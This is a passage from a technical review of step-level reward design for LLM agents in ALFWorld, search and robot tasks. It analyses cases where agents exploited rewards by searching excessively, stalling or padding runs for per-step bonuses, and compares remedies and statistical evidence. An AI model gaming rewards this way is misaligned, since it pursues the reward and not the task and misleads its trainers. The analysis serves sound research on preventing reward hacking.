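In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide which of two long answers is better, using search engines for Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical research. The model earned 1 for a correct decision and up to 0.5 for choosing the right tools, with a gate that withheld the tool reward if the decision was wrong. Without the gate, the model searched excessively in both training and testing, which they attribute to the strong reward for tool choice even when the decision was wrong. When they removed the tool reward entirely, the model avoided the tools and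 decided directly, and its performance dropped noticeably. With the gate, doubling the weight of the tool reward made no statistically significant difference.

This reward was stricter than a grounding reward, because a valid call to the wrong search engine earned nothing, but the model still exploited it by searching excessively. Hu, Shi and colleagues do not report how many extra searches it made.

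Verma first doubled the maximum length of the failing search agent's runs, in case they were ending too early. Training still collapsed, about a hundred steps later than before. Verma then multiplied the four additional reward terms by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and grows with correctness. According to the book, this stopped the hacking. A version without this factor didn't collapse but performed worse, and one with only the correctness reward collapsed by about step 600 after filling its runs with tool calls.

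Hu, Shi and colleagues saw the opposite of that last result in a model trained on correctness alone, which hardly searched. So a large number of tool calls does not by itself show that an agent is exploiting a reward for valid calls.

Verma describes an agent that searched a lot to look diligent, but the log for step 1,000 shows about one query per question. That would fit an agent that had learned to avoid the penalty on calls better than one padding its runs. Verma also planned to remove individual reward terms to see what each contributed, but one of those runs ran out of memory, another stopped early and a third had not started. None of them removed only the penalty for malformed calls, the term closest to a grounding reward.

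The third set of experiments used mathematics problems that a model answers in a single turn. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a bonus for responses that differed from its other attempts at the same problem. When they gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty kept the responses shorter, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct responses avoided both problems.

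A trainer who responds to longer runs by penalizing length may get short runs that still pursue the wrong goal. The bonus can also change which behavior is best, even though Hu, Zhang and colleagues derived it from a potential and cite the theorem that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their potential is not zero at the end of a response, so the bonus adds up to the diversity of the finished response, which differs from one response to another.

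### Whether anyone has shown hacking through executability alone

No published experiment appears to show an agent hacking a reward for executability alone. The nearest case is the code-writing experiment described earlier, which rewarded programs that ran without errors. The reward made errors rarer but slightly lowered the test pass rate under GDPO. That could be mild hacking, since a program that does less has fewer chances to crash, but under GRPO the pass rate mostly rose. The longer successful runs in *SPA-RL* are also ambiguous, because they could have come from better credit assignment rather than hacking.

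This absence is only weak evidence of safety. Most trainers give invalid actions a small penalty, which doesn't reward an agent for stalling, and many show the agent a list of valid actions. Few papers report how run length and repetition change with the size of a bonus. The incentive to stall follows from how the bonus adds up, but how often agents learn to stall in practice is unknown.

### Choosing a remedy

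The remedies act on different parts of the problem, and each can do damage of its own:

| Remedy | What it discourages | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on repeated observations | loops and repeated failures | necessary return trips |
| Rules against repeated commands | identical or empty calls | legitimate retries |
| Decaying the weight | hacking late in training | habits the agent still needs to learn |
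| Success gate | stalling in failed runs | learning before the first successes |
| Efficiency term | redundant calls and late finishes | searching and recovery |
| Step limit | very long runs | tasks that need more steps |

**Penalties on repetition** deal with loops most directly. However, an agent that looked in an empty sink basin while searching for a mug may have to return there to wash the mug, and it would be penalized because the basin's description hasn't changed. A single penalty of 1/40 of the success reward matters little. Exact matching of observations misses repetition when pages contain a clock or a changing advertisement, because every observation then looks new. The penalty also doesn't stop an agent from visiting one useless new place after another.

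If the trainer also gives a bonus, β, for executable actions, the penalty has to be larger than β. With *SPA-RL*'s β of 0.5 and a penalty of 1/40, each repeated executable step would still earn 0.475.

*Lean4AgenticRL* checks commands instead of observations. Its rules give a step −1 if it matches a pattern such as consecutive repetition or a command that does nothing, and 0 otherwise. Since these rules never give a positive reward, the agent cannot use them to increase its reward by adding steps. But repeating a command is sometimes useful, as when rerunning a test after changing the program, so a rule should account for whether anything has changed since the last run.

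**Decay** suits a reward that is useful mainly early in training, as a grounding reward often is. If the decay starts too late, the agent may already have learned to stall, and if it starts too early, the agent may not yet have learned which actions work. In groups where GRPO's normalization cancels β, as described in the previous section, a gradual decay has no effect until β is practically zero. Zhao and colleagues normalized the process reward separately, so their decay took effect gradually.

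**Success gates** have the most experimental support, but if a successful agent receives β for each executable action, it still earns more by finishing late. With β = 0.1 and a task reward of 1, an agent earns 1.8 for succeeding in 8 executable steps and 5 for succeeding in 40. Rewarding the fraction of actions that are executable, instead of their number, removes most of this incentive, though adding unnecessary executable actions can still raise the fraction a little.

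Verma's gate covers the penalties as well as the bonus, so an agent with a completely wrong answer is not penalized for malformed or redundant calls. Gating only the bonus would avoid this, because the penalties would then apply to every run. Any success gate is also a poor choice for an agent that has not yet completed a task, for the reason given earlier.

**Efficiency terms** penalize extra steps. *Synthesize and Reward* uses one because its reward for covering all the required steps otherwise encourages the agent to make more calls in the hope of matching them. If a task needs four calls, the agent loses reward only after the sixth, which leaves room to recover from a mistake or two. Setting this limit requires knowing how many calls a task needs, which is possible when the trainer has generated the task along with its solution. In ALFWorld, the number of steps depends on where an object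 such as a mug happens to be, so a tight limit would penalize bad luck and discourage searching.

**Step limits** are the easiest remedy to apply. A lower limit reduces the maximum reward an agent can earn by stalling, but the agent still has an incentive to stall. The video-editing agent reached its limit of 100 turns and lost its result. Limits can also hide what an agent is able to do. Verma's search agent seemed unable to answer questions that required several searches until a higher limit allowed it four turns, which raised its accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points.

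A small penalty on repeated observations, with no bonus for valid actions, is a reasonable first choice for a household agent like the one in the mug task. It penalizes both repeating the failing command and walking back and forth between counters, and the agent cannot earn anything by prolonging the run. If the trainer has a reason to keep a bonus, such as an agent that would otherwise quit early, a gate is worth adding once most groups contain some successful rollouts. Before then, a gate would withhold the bonus from every run, so it is safer to give the bonus a low weight and monitor run length closely.

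## Testing whether the grounding reward helps

Wang and colleagues tested the grounding reward most directly, by training agents with and without it. All their agents used the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and first learned from expert runs. At test time, each agent saw one worked example and wrote a thought before every action. It used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token.

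### Results in three environments

The ALFWorld test uses the 134 tasks in new rooms. ArCHer, RAGEN and StepAgent are earlier methods for training agents over several turns, and StepAgent also rewards individual steps for resembling an expert's. The numbers of completed tasks below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Success | Executability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
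| Supervised training only | 98 | 73.1% | 89.9% |
| PPO with the final reward | 99 | 73.9% | 90.4% |
| ArCHer | 101 | 75.4% | 88.6% |
| RAGEN | 101 | 75.4% | 90.1% |
| StepAgent | 101 | 75.4% | 91.5% |
| Full *SPA-RL* method | 106 | 79.1% | 93.7% |
| Without the grounding reward | 104 | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Without the progress reward | 104 | 77.6% | 94.2% |

The full method completed five more tasks than the best earlier methods. A higher executability rate did not always mean more completed tasks, since ArCHer had the lowest rate in the table but completed as many as StepAgent.

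In VirtualHome, the full method completed 53.4% of 247 tasks, 1.3 percentage points (about three tasks) more than RAGEN, and 81.6% of its actions were executable. In WebShop, it scored 64.1% on 200 tasks, 1.1 points (about two tasks) more than RAGEN. The WebShop figure may be an average score rather than a success rate, because 64.1% of 200 is not a whole number and WebShop gives partial credit.

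ALFWorld is the only environment for which Wang and colleagues published runs with each reward removed. VirtualHome would have been a better test of the grounding reward, because it still rejected almost a fifth of the agent's actions. WebShop could not have tested the grounding reward at all, because every action there was already executable.

The paper's text and its results table also disagree. The text gives the full method's executability rate in ALFWorld as 91.7%, but the table has 93.7%. The text reports 90.3% for the full method on cleaning tasks, but in the table that figure belongs to the agent trained without the grounding reward. The text also describes the method as better in five of the six task types, but in the table the method leads the earlier methods in two and ties for the lead in a third.

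### What a difference of two tasks can establish

With the grounding reward, the agent completed 106 of 134 tasks, and without it 104. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.791 × 0.209 / 134 + 0.776 × 0.224 / 134) ≈ 0.050

or 5.0 percentage points. The observed difference is 1.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +11 points. Detecting a true difference of 1.5 points four times out of five would take about 12,000 test tasks per agent.

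That calculation is too pessimistic, because both agents attempted the same tasks. A better comparison would count the tasks that only one of them completed. Wang and colleagues do not give that count, but their results for each task type set a minimum:

| Task type | Tasks | With grounding reward | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object | 24 | 23 | 20 | +3 |
| Clean and place | 31 | 26 | 28 | −2 |
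| Heat and place | 23 | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Cool and place | 21 | 13 | 14 | −1 |
| Examine under a lamp | 18 | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| Place two objects | 17 | 10 | 11 | −1 |

The agent with the grounding reward solved at least eight tasks that the other agent failed, and failed at least six that the other solved. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 6 would occur about 79% of the time. Even if the counts are exactly eight and six, which is the most favourable case, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +7 points, so the grounding reward could have helped noticeably, done nothing or done slight harm.

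The results by task type don't suggest a hidden benefit either. Heating, cooling and cleaning have similar preconditions, since the agent must hold the object and stand at the right appliance. If the grounding reward had taught preconditions in general, all three should have improved, but only heating did.

The full method's lead over PPO, at seven tasks, is somewhat better supported. Given the results by task type, the most uneven split possible is eight tasks that only the full method solved and one that only PPO solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For a split of 9 to 2, the figure is 6.5%, so even the main result is borderline on this test set.

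Greedy decoding doesn't make the results exactly repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores still varied with greedy decoding (temperature 0). In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "search" in one run and "check" in the other. This led to different first commands, and only one run fixed the bug. Results on 134 tasks would probably vary more than results on 500.

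Results also vary between training runs. Wang and colleagues report one result per method and no spread across runs, so the two-task difference might reverse if they trained both agents again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with the same problem. The statistical test was valid for the two runs it compared, but with so few runs nobody could estimate how much each method varies, so the test left open whether one method was really better.

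### The effect on executability

The grounding reward has more support as a way to make actions executable. As expected, adding it to the progress reward raised the executability rate from 91.1% to 93.7%, and the agent trained without the progress reward had the highest rate, 94.2%.

These results are still not conclusive. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the rate varied between rollouts. If its standard deviation was 15 points, the difference between two averages over 134 rollouts would have a standard error of 1.8 points, and a gain of 2.6 points would be within the usual margin of error. If the 91.7% in the text is the correct figure for the full method, the gain is only 0.6 points.

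Wang and colleagues also do not specify whether the agent trained without the progress reward received the final reward instead. In the full method, progress scores replace the final reward, so removing them would leave only g_t unless the final reward was restored. If g_t was the only reward, the agent completed six more tasks than after supervised training even though nothing in its reward depended on the task. Fewer wasted steps or chance might explain this. Training can also reduce failures whatever the reward, as Che and colleagues found when they rewarded their ALFWorld agents by coin flip.

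All of this evidence comes from one setting, α = 1 and β = 0.5. Wang and colleagues did not report results for other values of β, so a smaller bonus might have worked better or had no effect.

### Training a robot agent to recover from errors

*Replan for Error Recovery* reports a much larger test of a related reward. Wang, Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to direct a simulated robot arm, using the action reward and advantage rules described earlier. Their simulator can save and restore any state, so a test can begin in the middle of a task.

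The test set has 1,503 saved states, each from a different task not used in training. A third are starting states, a third come from partway through a task, and a third follow an error. In the error states, an object is in the wrong place, the arm blocks the camera's view, or a required object is missing.

Success means completing every part of the task. Error-free success also requires that the agent never picks up an irrelevant object, never misplaces an object, and ends the episode itself. The recovery rate is the share of error states in which the agent corrects the error, whether or not it then finishes the task.

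| Training | Success | Error-free success | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 18.96% | 10.64% | 42.52% |
| Full method | 34.14% | 20.89% | 65.47% |
| No action reward | 36.53% | 10.05% | 57.69% |
| Action reward without penalties for wrong objects or places | 32.01% | 2.80% | 57.09% |
| No outcome reward | 30.55% | 11.78% | 58.88% |
| No advantage rules | 27.21% | 10.64% | 52.89% |

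The full method raised error-free success by 10.25 points and the recovery rate by 22.95 points over the supervised starting point. With this many test states, each increase is more than seven standard errors, so luck in the choice of tasks cannot explain either gain.

About 70% of the gain in recovery came from blocked views, where the rate rose from 41% to 89%. An agent can clear the view with a single "home" command. On a real robot, the trained agent did this in 37 of 47 cases, while the supervised agent did it in none of 50. The recovery rate for misplaced objects, which take more planning to correct, rose only from 27% to 40%.

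Removing the action reward halved the rate of error-free success but left overall success about the same, since the small increase from 34.14% to 36.53% is within sampling error. The action reward therefore helped the agent finish tasks without errors, but did not help it finish more of them.

The action reward combines an execution term with the change in the state score, so this experiment doesn't isolate executability. A more informative experiment removed only the penalties for wrong objects and places, while still rewarding the agent for execution and progress. Its error-free success rate fell to 2.80%, well below that of the supervised model it started from. Picking up a candlestick irrelevant to the task is executable, so the execution term didn't discourage it.

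The advantage rules affected overall success more than any other change in the table. Wang, Fan and colleagues removed all three rules together, so the contribution of the rule for invalid actions is unknown.

Removing the rules cut success from 38.9% to 24.5% on tasks with at most ten parts, but made almost no difference on longer tasks (29.4% with the rules and 29.9% without). This is unexpected, because rules meant to assign credit to individual actions should matter at least as much in long tasks. Variation between training runs might explain it, as the paper gives only one result per setting.

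None of the three measures counts rejected commands. An agent could try to pick up a second object with its gripper full, have the command rejected, and still achieve error-free success. Wang, Fan and colleagues count malformed tool calls but not violated preconditions. Malformed calls fell from 55 turns to 19 with the full method. Their results support step-level feedback on whether an action improved the state. To test the execution term, they would have to remove only that term and count how many commands the simulator then rejected.

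### What an average executability rate hides

An agent can get a high executability rate by ignoring its task. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), an early study of household plans in VirtualHome, smaller models seemed to write executable plans more often than larger ones. Most of those plans repeated the example in the prompt, which was for a different task.

An average also doesn't show how many rollouts contain a failure or when it happens. Suppose that every rollout has eight actions and the environment accepts 93.7% of all actions. It might reject one action in about half of the rollouts, or every action in about 6% of them and none in the rest. A rejection at the first step lowers the average as much as one at the last step, although an early rejection can disrupt everything that follows.

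A test should therefore also include the first-error depth and the share of fully executable rollouts. Rezaeian and colleagues plot the share of rollouts still free of errors at each depth. This curve can penalise faster agents, because a rollout no longer counts towards it after ending. For example, an agent that finished every task in eight perfect steps would score 1 at depth 8 and 0 at depth 9. Dividing by the share of rollouts that reach each depth removes this effect.

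As with repetition, the method of averaging matters. Wang and colleagues calculate a rate for each rollout and then average the rates, while *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of agent measures, divides all valid actions by all actions. In the two mug runs from the first section, 8 of 8 and 19 of 50 actions were executable. The average of the two rates is 69%, while the rate across all 58 actions is 47%. A method that mainly shortens failed runs can therefore raise the rate across all actions without making the agent better at choosing them.

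Measuring how often an agent repeats an invalid action adds information that neither figure contains. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) compared two kinds of preparatory training for a 4-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld. In both cases, about half of the rollouts contained an invalid action (50.9% and 50.0%). But immediate repeats of the same invalid action made up 3.93% of all actions after one kind of training and 0.66% after the other.

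In the same study, later reinforcement learning raised one agent's success by 49.3 points but its share of valid actions by only 0.9 points. Evidently, the agent mostly still had to learn which valid action to choose.

### A protocol for a fuller test

A fuller test would be to train agents from the same supervised model for the same number of updates, varying only the reward.

| Setting | Reward at each step | What it tests |
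|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | final reward at the end | the value of any step-level reward |
| β = 0 | αc_t | progress without the grounding reward |
| g_t alone | βg_t | whether the agent learns to stall |
| Mixed reward | αc_t + βg_t | the full method |
| Constant bonus | αc_t + 0.94β | the effect of paying for longer rollouts |

The main comparison is between training with the mixed reward and training with β = 0. The run with g_t alone must also omit the final reward, to isolate what the agent learns from executability. If stalling is as attractive as the earlier calculations suggest, this agent's rollouts should get longer as its executability rises.

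The constant bonus is a useful comparison for agents that already act well. When 94% of actions are executable, g_t is 1 at nearly every step and mostly rewards the agent for continuing. A bonus of 0.94β per step gives almost the same total reward but contains no information about which actions failed. If training with this bonus works as well as training with the mixed reward, the agent did not benefit from learning which actions were executable. The constant multiplying β should be the supervised model's executability rate.

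**Seeds.** Each setting needs several training runs with different random seeds. For a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the required number of runs per setting is about

n = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. This reproduces the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues give for repeated tests of one agent, and the same calculation applies to training runs. If separately trained agents vary by 3 points, a 5-point difference needs six runs per setting, while the 1.5-point difference in *SPA-RL* would need 63. A trainer who can afford only six should therefore not expect to settle whether an effect of 1.5 points is real.

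**Environments.** ALFWorld's new rooms use the same commands and rules as its training rooms, so an agent can do well there by remembering that "cool" goes with "fridge", without learning to check preconditions in general. The test should include an environment with different rules, preferably one where the supervised agent still issues many commands that fail. It should also include a version of the task without a list of executable actions, since a list in the prompt can make it hard to tell how much the agent has learned.

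The decoding method can also affect the result. A greedy agent tends to repeat a failed command, so avoiding the first failure may help it more than it helps an agent that samples its actions. Testing the reward with both decoding methods would show whether its benefit depends on the method.

**Measures.** Success, executability, episode length and repetition belong in the same table, for each seed and each environment:

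| Measure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Success | number of tasks completed, in familiar and new environments |
| Executability | average per rollout, share of all actions, and share of rollouts with no rejection |
| First failure | step at which it occurs and its cause |
| Episode length | successful and failed rollouts separately |
| Repetition | repeated valid and invalid actions separately |

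Recording the cause of the first failure is useful because a grounding reward should mainly reduce violated preconditions. If only malformed output becomes rarer, a stricter parser or a better prompt might have the same effect. *Defining AI Agents* measures repetition as one minus the ratio of different actions or states to steps. An agent that walks between two counters for 50 steps scores 0.96 on this measure but has an executability rate of 100%, so the measure can reveal the kind of stalling that Dupty and colleagues found.

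Every agent should attempt the same tasks from the same starting states, and the report should count the tasks that only one agent solved. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) does this in ALFWorld with three training runs per method. The episodes that its own agent solved and GiGPO didn't were more than three times as numerous as those that GiGPO solved and its agent didn't. It also plotted how the agents spent their steps in six episodes that only its own agent solved. The GiGPO and GRPO agents both kept returning to places they had already visited, and the GRPO agent also issued actions that had no effect. A grounding reward might have helped with the ineffective actions, but not with the return visits.

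With six seeds, the five settings need 30 training runs, and testing other values of β would add more. A trainer with a smaller budget could start with β = 0, the mixed reward and the constant bonus, which need 18 runs. This is a realistic amount of work for models the size of the one in *SPA-RL*, which Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch on a machine with eight GPUs.
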